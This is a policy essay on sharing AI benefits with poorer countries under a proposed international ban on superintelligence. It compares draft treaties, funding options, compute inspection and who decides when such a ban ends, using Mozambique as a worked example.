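Votes seem to have mattered less than money. Under the biological convention, any poor state can block a decision, but it can't make a rich one pay. Developing countries can't outvote the donors to the ozone fund either. Once the donors have agreed on a total, developing countries' seats give them influence over which projects get money. That influence is valuable because it prevents the fund from becoming a tool of the donors' foreign policy, but it would have been useless if the donors had contributed nothing.

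A firm duty and a strong vote can even be a disadvantage if they drive away the states that have to pay, as happened with the seabed treaty. In 1982, developing countries had enough votes to write the rules they wanted, and the rich states stayed away. The ozone donors had a reason to stay, because CFCs from a factory in India would have thinned the ozone layer over Europe as well. When they paid to close the factory, they also protected themselves. American mining companies saw no such benefit in having to sell their technology to a competitor.

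A ban on superintelligence is more like the ozone treaty in this respect, because the leading states need everyone else to comply. But they would gain more from paying some states than others. India and China both made CFCs and were expanding production, so donors set aside an extra $80 million to cover them when they joined. India or the United Arab Emirates might be able to bargain the same way over AI, since either could plausibly host a large training run, but Mozambique could not make that threat.

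The draft AI treaties mostly repeat the weaker promises. The duty in Miotti's draft to work in good faith on distributing benefits has no more content than Article X, and the voluntary contributions in the If Anyone Builds It treaty resemble the nuclear agency's fund for technical cooperation. MIRI's draft guarantees funding from the members of its Executive Council, but for running the coalition, not for helping poorer members. None of the drafts lets a poor state postpone a costly duty because help has not arrived. Drafters could safely add such a clause for monitoring small clusters, but not for the ban on superintelligence.

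Mozambique's best hope would be for larger developing countries to bargain for a general rule instead of a deal for themselves. India refused to agree without money, but the fund it joined was open to every developing country that met the 0.3-kilogram test. Most of the 144 countries the fund has helped never made any CFCs.

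## What could be shared under a ban, and at what cost and risk

The ozone fund mostly paid factories to replace equipment, so its managers knew roughly what to buy. It is less obvious what a fund attached to a ban on superintelligence should buy for Mozambique. Dennis and colleagues distinguish three things that leading states and companies could share: resources for developing AI (such as chips and technical training), access to finished AI systems, and money. They were writing about a world where AI development continues, and a ban would change how well each option works.

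A ban makes sharing easier in one respect. Dennis and colleagues worry that giving away chips could slow frontier progress, and that companies would refuse to give up money they needed for their next big training run. A ban would stop those runs. An American company could then lend chips to a Kenyan university without falling behind its rivals, although it would lose whatever it could have earned by using them itself.

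### Chips, skills and data

Governments could send chips abroad, pay for developers in poorer countries to rent them, or set up a shared pool, much as European states share particle accelerators at CERN. Under a low training ceiling, recipients would mostly use the chips to run and adapt existing models. For instance, a team in Mozambique could train a downloaded model on Makhuwa, which millions of people there speak.

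This would answer the complaint that a ban turns poorer countries into mere customers, because local engineers would decide what to build. But American companies would still own models that nobody else could lawfully train. The chips would also wear out within a few years, and Mozambique would then need another gift or a lot of money to replace them.

A ban makes sharing chips harder, because inspectors have to watch any that could help to build a forbidden model. Scher and colleagues think that inspectors could find a site with 10,000 chips fairly easily, but that one with fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find. If the leading states gave 100 H100s to each of 100 countries, and each country kept them at one site with two resident inspectors, as American nuclear power plants have, the treaty would need 200 inspectors for these chips alone. Placing the same 10,000 chips in ten regional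 centres would require 20. MIRI's draft favours regional centres, because its technical body could order a state to gather its chips into fewer places.

Large centres, however, would give inspectors much less time to notice that something was wrong. A thousand H100s could reach the training ceiling in 12 days, while 100 would need about four months.

Engineers could reduce the danger by connecting the chips with slow cables. With the methods of 2025, training a model requires much faster connections than running one, so a centre with slow cables could run a model that answers doctors' questions but would struggle to train a large one. The centre would be less useful to the team working on Makhuwa, which might need a small, closely supervised area with faster connections.

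Owning chips would also give a country less independence than it might expect. Under MIRI's draft, operators would have to turn chips off whenever inspectors couldn't verify their use. The monitoring could include switches that let the Executive Council disable the chips remotely. The United States and China could jointly shut down chips in Maputo, for example.

Sharing skills and data causes fewer problems of this kind. Dennis and colleagues cite a finding that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India in 2022 stayed there, so a training programme also has to create jobs worth staying for. Data can be cheaper to share. For example, the Canadian company Cohere's Aya project collected and published text in dozens of neglected languages. Dennis and colleagues would also consider sharing information about training methods, but MIRI's draft would forbid teaching or publishing some of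 it.

### Access to models

A company can share a model over the internet without sending anyone chips. For example, a clinic in Mozambique could use a model that runs in a data centre in Texas. The company can look for misuse, limit what people do with the model and block dangerous users, and inspectors have no new hardware to watch.

Access also comes closest to replacing what a low ceiling would take away. But the clinic would depend on a foreign company, that company's government and an internet connection, and could lose access because of any one of them.

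Price is another obstacle. In January 2025, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, according to Dennis and colleagues. A year's subscription cost at least a fifth of the average annual income in a low-income country. AI companies could charge less in poorer countries, as Netflix and Microsoft do, but customers in rich countries might then disguise their location to get the lower price. Selling through hospitals and schools would largely prevent this. Governments could also pay part of the price. The US Export-Import Bank has financed foreign purchases of American AI, but authorised only about $8 million for this between January 2020 and September 2023.

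Downloaded models offer more independence because the developer can't take them back, but this is also a risk if they turn out to be dangerous. However, *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University report by Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026), points out that an open licence doesn't make a model usable for people who lack the data, computing power and expertise to run it.

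A treaty could combine the two kinds of access. Hospitals would normally use the strongest permitted models remotely and keep an older, downloaded model as a backup. If Washington cut off the remote service, doctors would have to rely on the backup for a while, and its answers would be worse.

### Money

Sharing money requires no inspectors and doesn't tie a hospital to a particular AI model. A government could spend it on AI, but also on power lines or malaria drugs, which many people in a poor country need more. Money therefore suits claims based on poverty better than chips or chatbots do. But money alone doesn't train engineers or build data centres, and Dennis and colleagues note that it may do little for countries that want a part in developing AI. Under a treaty that restricted chip-making equipment, a country might have enough money for a chip factory but find nobody allowed to sell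 it the machines.

A ban would also affect where the money could come from. Under the proposed Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise to give away part of their profits above a very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of the world's economic output. A ban might prevent any company from earning that much, and the clause would then pay nothing. Another proposal is a public fund that would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends. Dennis and colleagues like that the fund would grow as AI disrupted more of the economy. But AI shares would probably fall when governments agreed to a ban, just when poorer members first needed the money. Fixed contributions from the leading states, or a small levy on ordinary AI revenue, would be more dependable.

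Governments would also have to decide how to divide the money. India has about 40 times as many people as Mozambique, so if every state got the same amount, each Mozambican would receive about 40 times as much as each Indian. Dennis and colleagues raise the related problem of whether the money should go to a country's government or directly to its people. Officials may steal or misdirect money that goes through a government, but if foreigners pay people directly, they take a large public decision away from that government.

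### What $10 million would buy in Mozambique

Suppose the leading states offer Mozambique $10 million over four years. It could build a monitored computing centre near Maputo and share it with neighbouring countries, pay for health workers to use AI models, or give the money to poor households.

| Use of the money | Costs over four years | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| Regional computing centre | Chips $4.0 million; building, servers, cooling and backup power $2.1 million; electricity $0.9 million; internet connection $0.5 million; staff and repairs $2.5 million | 128 H100s, or about 4.5 million hours of use of one chip |
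| Access to models | For each health worker: AI $864, mobile data $240, phone and solar charger $150 | Access for about 8,000 health workers |
| Cash | Delivery $1 million | $500 each for 18,000 households |

The chip price is from 2025. The AI price, $18 a month, is Dennis and colleagues' figure for moderate use of a leading model in early 2025. The other prices are rough assumptions, including 15 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity, $10,000 a month for the centre's internet connection and $5 a month for each health worker's mobile data.

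If the centre's chips were always busy, each hour of use would cost about $2.20, roughly the price of renting an H100 abroad. If they were idle half the time, it would cost about $4.50. They might well be idle, because if each group of eight chips produced 5,000 tokens a second, the centre could produce nearly 14 million 500-token answers a day. That is far more than people would request in a country where most are offline. The centre would also use as much electricity as about 3,000 homes using 500 kilowatt-hours a year each.

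The centre would still be the only one of the three to give local engineers much practice in running and adapting large models. In about nine days, it could complete a 10²³ FLOP adaptation of an old model, the largest that could be approved under MIRI's draft. But it could also finish a run at the training ceiling in three months, so it would need inspectors. Maputo's airport would help, because Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to travel from an international airport to any such site within 12 hours.

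For each health worker, $18 a month would pay for about 2,000 answers of 500 tokens, plus a good deal of text for the model to read. Few nurses would need that many answers. AI of the same quality has probably become much cheaper since early 2025. At the slowest rate of decline that Epoch AI found, the $18 would have fallen to $2 within a year, and the grant would then cover about 20,600 health workers instead of 8,000. About 80% of the money would then go on phones, chargers and mobile data, and the cheaper AI becomes, the more a programme for sharing it resembles an ordinary programme for getting people online.

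Cash would reach about one household for every health worker the cheaper AI would reach, although each worker might treat hundreds of patients. If the government divided the $10 million equally among everyone in the country, each person would get less than 30 cents. It could instead buy about two million treated bed nets at $5 each. A health minister might reasonably prefer the nets to any amount of AI, especially for villages where the nearest clinic has no nurse to use a chatbot.

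The computing centre therefore looks like the weakest choice for Mozambique acting alone. It would make more sense if several countries already had engineers waiting for chips, or if hospitals couldn't lawfully send patients' records abroad. Kenya, which has a larger technology industry, might choose differently.

### Five reasons sharing might fail

Dennis and colleagues describe five difficulties that could affect chips, access and money alike.

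Markets already spread AI widely, so some sharing might be redundant. People in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models such as Meta's Llama 2, and subsidising a chatbot for a lawyer in Nairobi who already pays for it would be pointless. But markets leave out people who can't get online. Only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa used the internet in 2023, and one study found that 47% of the region's city dwellers had access, compared with 12% of people in rural areas. Companies also serve some languages badly. According to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a November 2026 summary of work by the UN's scientific panel on AI, models perform much worse in many under-represented languages, and people can get round their safety protections more easily in some of them. Donors can avoid redundancy by paying for what companies neglect, such as internet access and better performance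 in these languages.

Sharing the gains from AI might also be hard to achieve. In 2023, only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN's target of giving 0.7% of national income in foreign aid, and voters may be no keener to give away the gains from AI. A ban provides a better motive than charity because the leading states need other countries to comply, though they need Mozambique less than India. Gifts can also fail when recipients lack what they need to use them, for instance when a university receives chips but has no engineers. Donors could instead fund a complete service, such as an AI system that reads chest X-rays in 50 hospitals, along with the electricity, internet connections and repairs it needs.

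Dennis and colleagues worry that sharing AI could let more people misuse it, for example to develop biological weapons, and could bring more companies into competition at the frontier, which would lead them to test their models less carefully. A ban would address much of the worry about competition by forbidding everyone to train the most powerful models, but people could still misuse existing models. Donors could limit the danger by sharing general models only through supervised services and concentrating on narrow applications. Recipients may lose rather little under this approach, since the UN panel found that AI designed for specific tasks has already brought documented benefits in health and farming.

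Rivalry between the United States and China might limit what they share and with whom. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) fear that each power will use gifts of AI to gain influence, and that poorer countries will have to choose between them. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), whose writing group came mostly from Chinese institutions, says export controls are reducing the room for cooperation. On the other hand, a country with two rival suppliers can bargain. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India, with its huge market, might be able to demand help in developing AI as well as access to it. A treaty could protect smaller countries by forbidding exclusive deals, so that accepting American computing credits wouldn't stop Mozambique from using a Chinese model. But if the United States and China ran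 the ban together, they might agree not to outbid each other, and poorer countries would lose some of their bargaining power.

Finally, leading states might use shared benefits for coercion. They could restrict trade in a technology that would otherwise have spread and offer to relax the restriction in return for something else, or threaten to withdraw a service. A treaty can make this harder by requiring long notice before a supplier ends a service and several years' funding in advance, since money already received is the hardest benefit to take back. Suppliers would still need to be able to cut off a customer who was trying to build a forbidden model, but they need not be allowed to cut off a hospital over its government's votes at the UN. No court could reliably force a superpower to restore access, so the hospital would still want its downloaded model.

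### What governments and banks have offered so far

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global fund on AI with a target of $3 billion (UN News, 2026). In the speech, published by the United Nations, he said the fund should provide skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems". The $3 billion would pay for 300 grants like the one to Mozambique, but it is only a target. Guterres also announced that governments had agreed to a more modest step, a network for cooperation on building AI skills and capacity in developing countries.

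In 2025, the UN Secretary-General set out voluntary ways to pay for AI capacity building in a report to the General Assembly. According to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*, they include bonds that raise money now against donors' later pledges, and forgiving a country's debts if it spends the money on AI capacity instead. Debt forgiveness could appeal to a heavily indebted country such as Mozambique, but the country would have to spend the savings on AI even if its clinics needed drugs more.

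A programme of the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme has got further. Whitehead (2026), in *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*, reported in October that the two organisations were starting work in five countries. They aim to attract $1 billion or more but have not yet raised that sum.

China launched a World AI Cooperation Organization with 29 signatory countries in July 2026, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026). The organization gives China a forum for offering technology to developing countries, but signing up doesn't by itself fund chips or training.

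Other ideas exist only as recommendations. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) proposes that India's public supercomputers provide computing credits and host models in many languages for partner countries. It also suggests patent pools, in which companies license their inventions together on easier terms, as some drug makers have done, but these pools would not cover trade secrets.

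Some developing countries have not waited for a global scheme. Nigeria, for example, has N-ATLAS, an open model for several languages. International recognition for such work has been slow. The Digital Public Goods Alliance certifies open software and data that help countries develop, but it had not yet certified any AI systems when Stinckwich and colleagues published their report.

None of these programmes depends on a ban, so poorer countries could benefit from them whether or not they signed one. A treaty could still make a large difference to the UN's proposed fund, which has a purpose and a target but which no government is obliged to pay into.

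## Who runs the ban and who is ready to build when it ends

Even if a treaty obliged governments to pay into such a fund, Mozambique would face the risk that others could later cancel the obligation or end the ban itself, as the United States and China could under MIRI's draft.

### A council of two

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, these two countries govern through the Executive Council, and MIRI expects them to be its members "initially and perhaps ultimately". The Council sets policy, adopts the budget and appoints the head of the technical body. It can act only if all members agree, and any member can veto a decision by the technical body.

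Other parties can give their views but have no vote. Each sends a representative to the division that defines restricted research, though either Council member can overrule the division. The Council may invite parties of its choosing to its debates. It must hold a review conference for all parties every three years, but the conference can't change the agreement.

Any party may recommend an amendment, but the Council can ignore it. If the United States and China agree on an amendment, it takes effect for everyone. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues write that major revisions need "substantial support from the parties", but the amendment article itself requires only the Council's consent. Even the Non-Proliferation Treaty is less one-sided, because an amendment to it needs a majority of all parties, including the five nuclear powers, and binds only the states that ratify it.

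Inspections are just as unequal. Before a Brazilian company starts a mid-sized training run, inspectors from the United States and China must be on site and approve the run in writing, and either can demand changes. A company in California would also need a Chinese inspector's approval, but no company would need Brazil's. The technical body must also give Washington and Beijing everything it learns, unfiltered, and has no such duty to anyone else. The draft gives the company's secrets some protection by barring inspectors from taking data away from the site.

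Any party can ask for a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a site where it suspects forbidden work. The Council has to approve each one unanimously, so the United States could block an inspection if Kenya suspected a secret training run in Nevada. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues cite as their model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote to stop it. The American veto would matter more to Kenya than to China, because China has its own satellites and spies, while Kenya would have little else to rely on.

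The same problem arises if Kenya accuses the United States of breaking the agreement. The Council decides whether there was a violation, and the draft doesn't require an accused member to step aside.

### Why the council is so small

Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement can work without the two leading powers, and that both will have outsized influence whatever the agreement says. They also want rules that can be changed quickly, and a conference of 190 governments would struggle to do that. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower the training ceiling at once, and the Council would then have thirty days to confirm the change.

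The draft leaves room for more members on the Council. Scher and colleagues expect these might be states with significant power or specific leverage over AI, which could help the Netherlands or South Korea but probably not Mozambique. They compare the Council to the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but that board has 35 members from every region.

Council members also pay the whole regular budget. Funders often want control, and a poor state might gladly accept fewer votes in return for paying nothing. But the ozone fund's donors provide nearly all its money and still share decisions equally with the recipients, so paying more doesn't have to mean having more control.

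Mozambique could hardly gain a vote in how the ban is run by threatening to stay out. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could make the ban work without every country joining. If that is right, the leading states need the Netherlands' signature far more than Mozambique's.

### The price of leaving

A state that disliked an amendment could withdraw from MIRI's agreement with 12 months' notice, if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. During that year, it would have to hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. Afterwards, it could still face sanctions or military strikes if there was credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

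Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this rule goes beyond earlier treaties. Their worry about states that join, build up and then leave is a good reason for it. But the rule would also make it very hard for South Korea or Brazil to reject a change that two other governments had made.

The United States would also have to surrender its chips. It has far more to lose, but it is hard to see who would remove the chips from Tennessee if it refused. Scher and colleagues suggest stronger measures that they left out of the draft. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let each country permanently disable the other's clusters. New chips could stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licences. The leading states could also move important AI infrastructure to third countries, which could confiscate it if its owner withdrew.

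The last two ideas could give non-frontier states real power. If India, Kenya and Brazil each had to renew the licences for American chips, Washington would have to take their views seriously. But one of them might refuse during a trade dispute, and a hospital somewhere would lose its AI. Requiring only two of the three to agree would reduce that risk.

### A yearly conference without voting rules

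Miotti's draft looks more democratic because all parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the treaty and its training ceiling. But it has no rule for voting at these meetings. If a majority could decide, poorer states could outvote the United States and China. If every state had to agree, any of them could block a lower ceiling, even as better algorithms made the existing one less safe each year.

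The parties would also negotiate in good faith to create an international agency, which would check compliance and adjust the ceiling. The draft leaves open who would have seats in the agency, who would pay for it and what would happen if it disagreed with the yearly conference. Reports of dangerous projects would go to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China have vetoes along with Russia, Britain and France.

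Leaving would be much easier than under MIRI's agreement, because a state would give six months' notice and keep its chips. That would protect Brazil from being trapped, but it would also let the United States leave with everything it needed to build superintelligence.

Any two states could bring Miotti's treaty into force by ratifying it, so a group of non-frontier states could start without the frontier states and write the voting rules themselves. At first, the treaty would restrain nobody close to building superintelligence, and the frontier states might demand new rules as a condition of joining, as rich states did with the seabed treaty.

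### Who decides that superintelligence is safe

The 2025 Statement sets two conditions for ending its prohibition, scientific consensus and public support. MIRI's draft agreement includes neither condition, has unlimited duration, and has no article on how it ends. Because the United States and China can amend it together, they could also lift the ban together, and either could keep it in force indefinitely. They might also never formally lift it, since the technical body could gradually raise the training ceiling as long as neither objected.

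In the paper that accompanies the draft, Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions, including a long record of success in aligning AI, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored development project. World leaders might also want to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power first. These conditions are sensible, but two governments could ignore them without breaking the agreement. The current president of one of the two has called concerns about AI risks a "hoax", Dunya News reported.

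Under Miotti's draft, the agency may lift the moratorium if it has "compelling evidence" that it can build superintelligence safely. The agency would also do the research, so it would be judging its own work.

A separate group of scientists could check that judgement, possibly the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the South Centre's *Leading Global Artificial Intelligence Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), a policy brief by Aishwarya Narayanan and Danish. The panel's co-chairs are Maria Ressa of the Philippines and Yoshua Bengio of Canada. But the panel's job is to assess published research, and under MIRI's draft the detailed results of tests on new models would normally be secret. Its members would need access to those results. Many of the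 other people who understood the results might work for companies that would profit from lifting the ban.

Public support is harder to establish. Even if everyone in the United States and China agreed, nearly 80% of the people who would share the danger would have had no say. China holds no competitive national elections, so its government could announce that the public agreed. A vote in the UN General Assembly would include almost every country, but Tuvalu's vote would count as much as India's, and many of those governments would be no more answerable to their people than China's. Opinion polls in every region would avoid some of these problems, though people's answers might depend heavily on who they expected to benefit.

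Giving poorer states a vote would not necessarily prolong the ban. If Bostrom is right that poor and sick people lose most by waiting, Niger might want to lift the ban sooner than Norway would.

### Who could start first

Suppose the ban ended tomorrow and superintelligence required a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP, twenty times the size of Grok 4's. Nobody knows the real figure, but the differences between states would be similar for any very large run. The table assumes, as before, that chips run at half their top speed.

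| Who trains the model | Computing capacity in H100s | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee | About 1.1 million | Between three and four months |
| Huawei's data centre at Horinger | About 81,000 | Nearly 4 years |
| A Brazilian team with rented chips | 1,000 | More than 300 years |
| The imagined centre near Maputo | 128 | About 2,500 years |

Brazil could rent more chips, but so could everyone else, and the chips' owners might prefer to use them themselves. A temporary ban might therefore only postpone the inequality that superintelligence would bring. Supporters who defend a ban as a way to prevent that inequality need one that lasts or ends on different terms.

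A long ban would erode some of the leading companies' head start. The chips in Tennessee today would be scrap by 2046, though an owner still running permitted AI would keep replacing them. The lead in skilled people might fade faster. A 35-year-old researcher who stopped work on frontier models this year would be 55 by then, and MIRI's draft would forbid teaching prohibited methods to a successor. But the leading companies would still have their old models, data centres and electricity supply to help them start again.

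Poorer states could also benefit from waiting by using those years to build power stations and train engineers. They would be better prepared in 2046 than they are now, though not enough for Mozambique to compete with Tennessee. A sensible treaty wouldn't be designed to make that possible, because a new race among more countries would be more dangerous than the old one.

### Giving other states a vote on lifting

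The need for speed is a good reason to let a few governments tighten the rules, but a much weaker reason to let them lift the ban alone. If new research made small training runs dangerous, the world might have only days to respond, whereas a decision that superintelligence was safe could usually wait for a vote.

A treaty could therefore keep a small council for emergencies and require a wider vote to raise the ceiling or end the ban. That vote could copy the ozone fund's voting rule and require separate majorities among the leading states and among all other states, so that neither group could lift the ban alone.

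Scher and colleagues write that if a secret project seemed close to superintelligence, world leaders might think it safer to end the agreement and build their own first. A treaty could include an emergency procedure for this case, but governments could abuse it by exaggerating what a rival was doing.

Some states might also sell their votes. A government could oppose lifting the ban, whatever the evidence, until somebody offered it enough money. That would be less of a problem if the treaty had already settled what each state would receive. No vote could physically stop a superpower determined to leave, but it would make clear that the superpower was breaking its word.

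### Building it together

The globally monitored project that Scher and colleagues suggest would help with safety, but monitoring alone wouldn't make the result fairer. Inspectors from fifty countries could watch an American company build superintelligence in Tennessee, and the company would still own it. Other states would have a claim to what the project produced only if they owned part of the project.

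Governments have shared a valuable technology this way before. Intelsat, an international consortium for communications satellites, began in 1964 with the United States holding about 61% of the votes. That share fell as other countries joined and used the satellites more. Smaller members never controlled Intelsat, but they had access to a system they could not have built themselves.

A joint project would also make the differences in the table less important, provided nobody else was allowed to build superintelligence. Brazil wouldn't need a million chips of its own if it owned part of the only project. But a single project would concentrate power in whoever physically controlled it. If it were in Tennessee, American soldiers could quickly take it over. Putting the machines in several countries, so that none could run the system alone, would make a takeover harder but the project slower and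 more expensive.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) likewise proposes spreading data centres and important parts of the chip supply chain across countries, but specifically democratic ones. That might include Brazil and Ghana but leave out many of the poorest states.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument about timing also applies to a ban, though they don't write about one. They point out that the United States and China could promise now that whichever builds superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each has a reason to agree only while it might still lose.

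They argue that a guarantee of 20% of the world's power and resources is worth more to a state than a 20% chance of having all of them. Suppose winning everything would make a state 1,000 times richer, losing would leave its wealth unchanged, and every doubling of wealth is equally valuable. Becoming 1,000 times richer takes about ten doublings, so a 20% chance of it is worth two doublings on average. A guaranteed 20% would make the state 200 times richer, which is about 7.6 doublings. The guarantee is therefore worth nearly four times as much as the gamble.

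This assumes that governments mainly want to be rich. One that cared more about staying ahead of its rival might prefer the gamble.

Mozambique can't trade its chance of winning for a guaranteed share, because everyone already knows it won't win. The argument gives the United States and China a reason to insure each other, but they could do so without including anyone else. The seabed treaty's promise of technology similarly failed in part because everyone knew in 1982 which countries had companies that could mine the ocean floor.

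Including other states might be fairly cheap, however. In the example, a winner that gave a tenth of the full prize to the rest of the world would be 900 times richer instead of 1,000 times, a loss of about a seventh of one doubling. The leading states could accept that loss in exchange for broad support for the ban. Poorer states have the most to offer when the treaty needs signatures and inspectors need access to their territory, so they should ask for the terms then rather than when the ban is about to end.

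A long ban might make agreement easier. If governments in 2030 expected it to last until 2060, they could be less sure who would lead when it ended, and India might see itself as a possible leader.

Getting the winner to keep its promise would be much harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge this, and suggest that AI might eventually help states make commitments that others can trust. Basing a treaty on such technology would be very risky. It would be safer to give other states something valuable before the ban ended, such as shares in a joint project, staff inside it and machines on their own soil. Even these arrangements might fail if the owner of a superintelligence decided to ignore them.

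### What developing countries asked for in 2026

At a Security Council session on AI in September, the Democratic Republic of Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, said that developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users". She also objected to giving them standards they had too little part in writing. Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, who chaired the session, said that five delegations had raised AI at the UN four years ago and 128 had done so this year. Guterres wanted developing nations to have an equal voice. All three were talking about AI rules in general, but a council of two would not satisfy them.

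Their main regular forum is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly set up in August 2025. Estonia and El Salvador chaired the first session in Geneva in July. During the preparations, the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, pointed to the lack of digital infrastructure, connectivity and skills. It also wanted governments to keep a strong role in a forum open to companies and campaigners. Narayanan and Danish also ask for finance and technology transfer, and for money to help poorer countries take part. They want the third session held in the Global South because travel and visas make Geneva and New York difficult for many delegates.

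The first session ended with a call for an inclusive and collaborative system of AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Guterres told delegates that any future agreement must be "worthy of global trust". The Dialogue can't make such an agreement itself, because its mandate is to hold discussions and share good practice, and its chairs write only a summary.

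The UN Dialogue would be a poor place to run a ban, which needs secret information and quick decisions, but it could be a good place to work out the terms for ending one. Developing countries could use it to agree on what they want before Washington and Beijing present them with a finished text, and they would have more influence as a group than by bargaining separately. The next session is due in New York, and in 2027 governments will also review the Global Digital Compact, the UN agreement that led to the Dialogue. So far, developing countries have mostly asked for a say in general terms. They could now make specific demands, such as a vote on when a ban ends and a share in whatever the leading states build afterwards.
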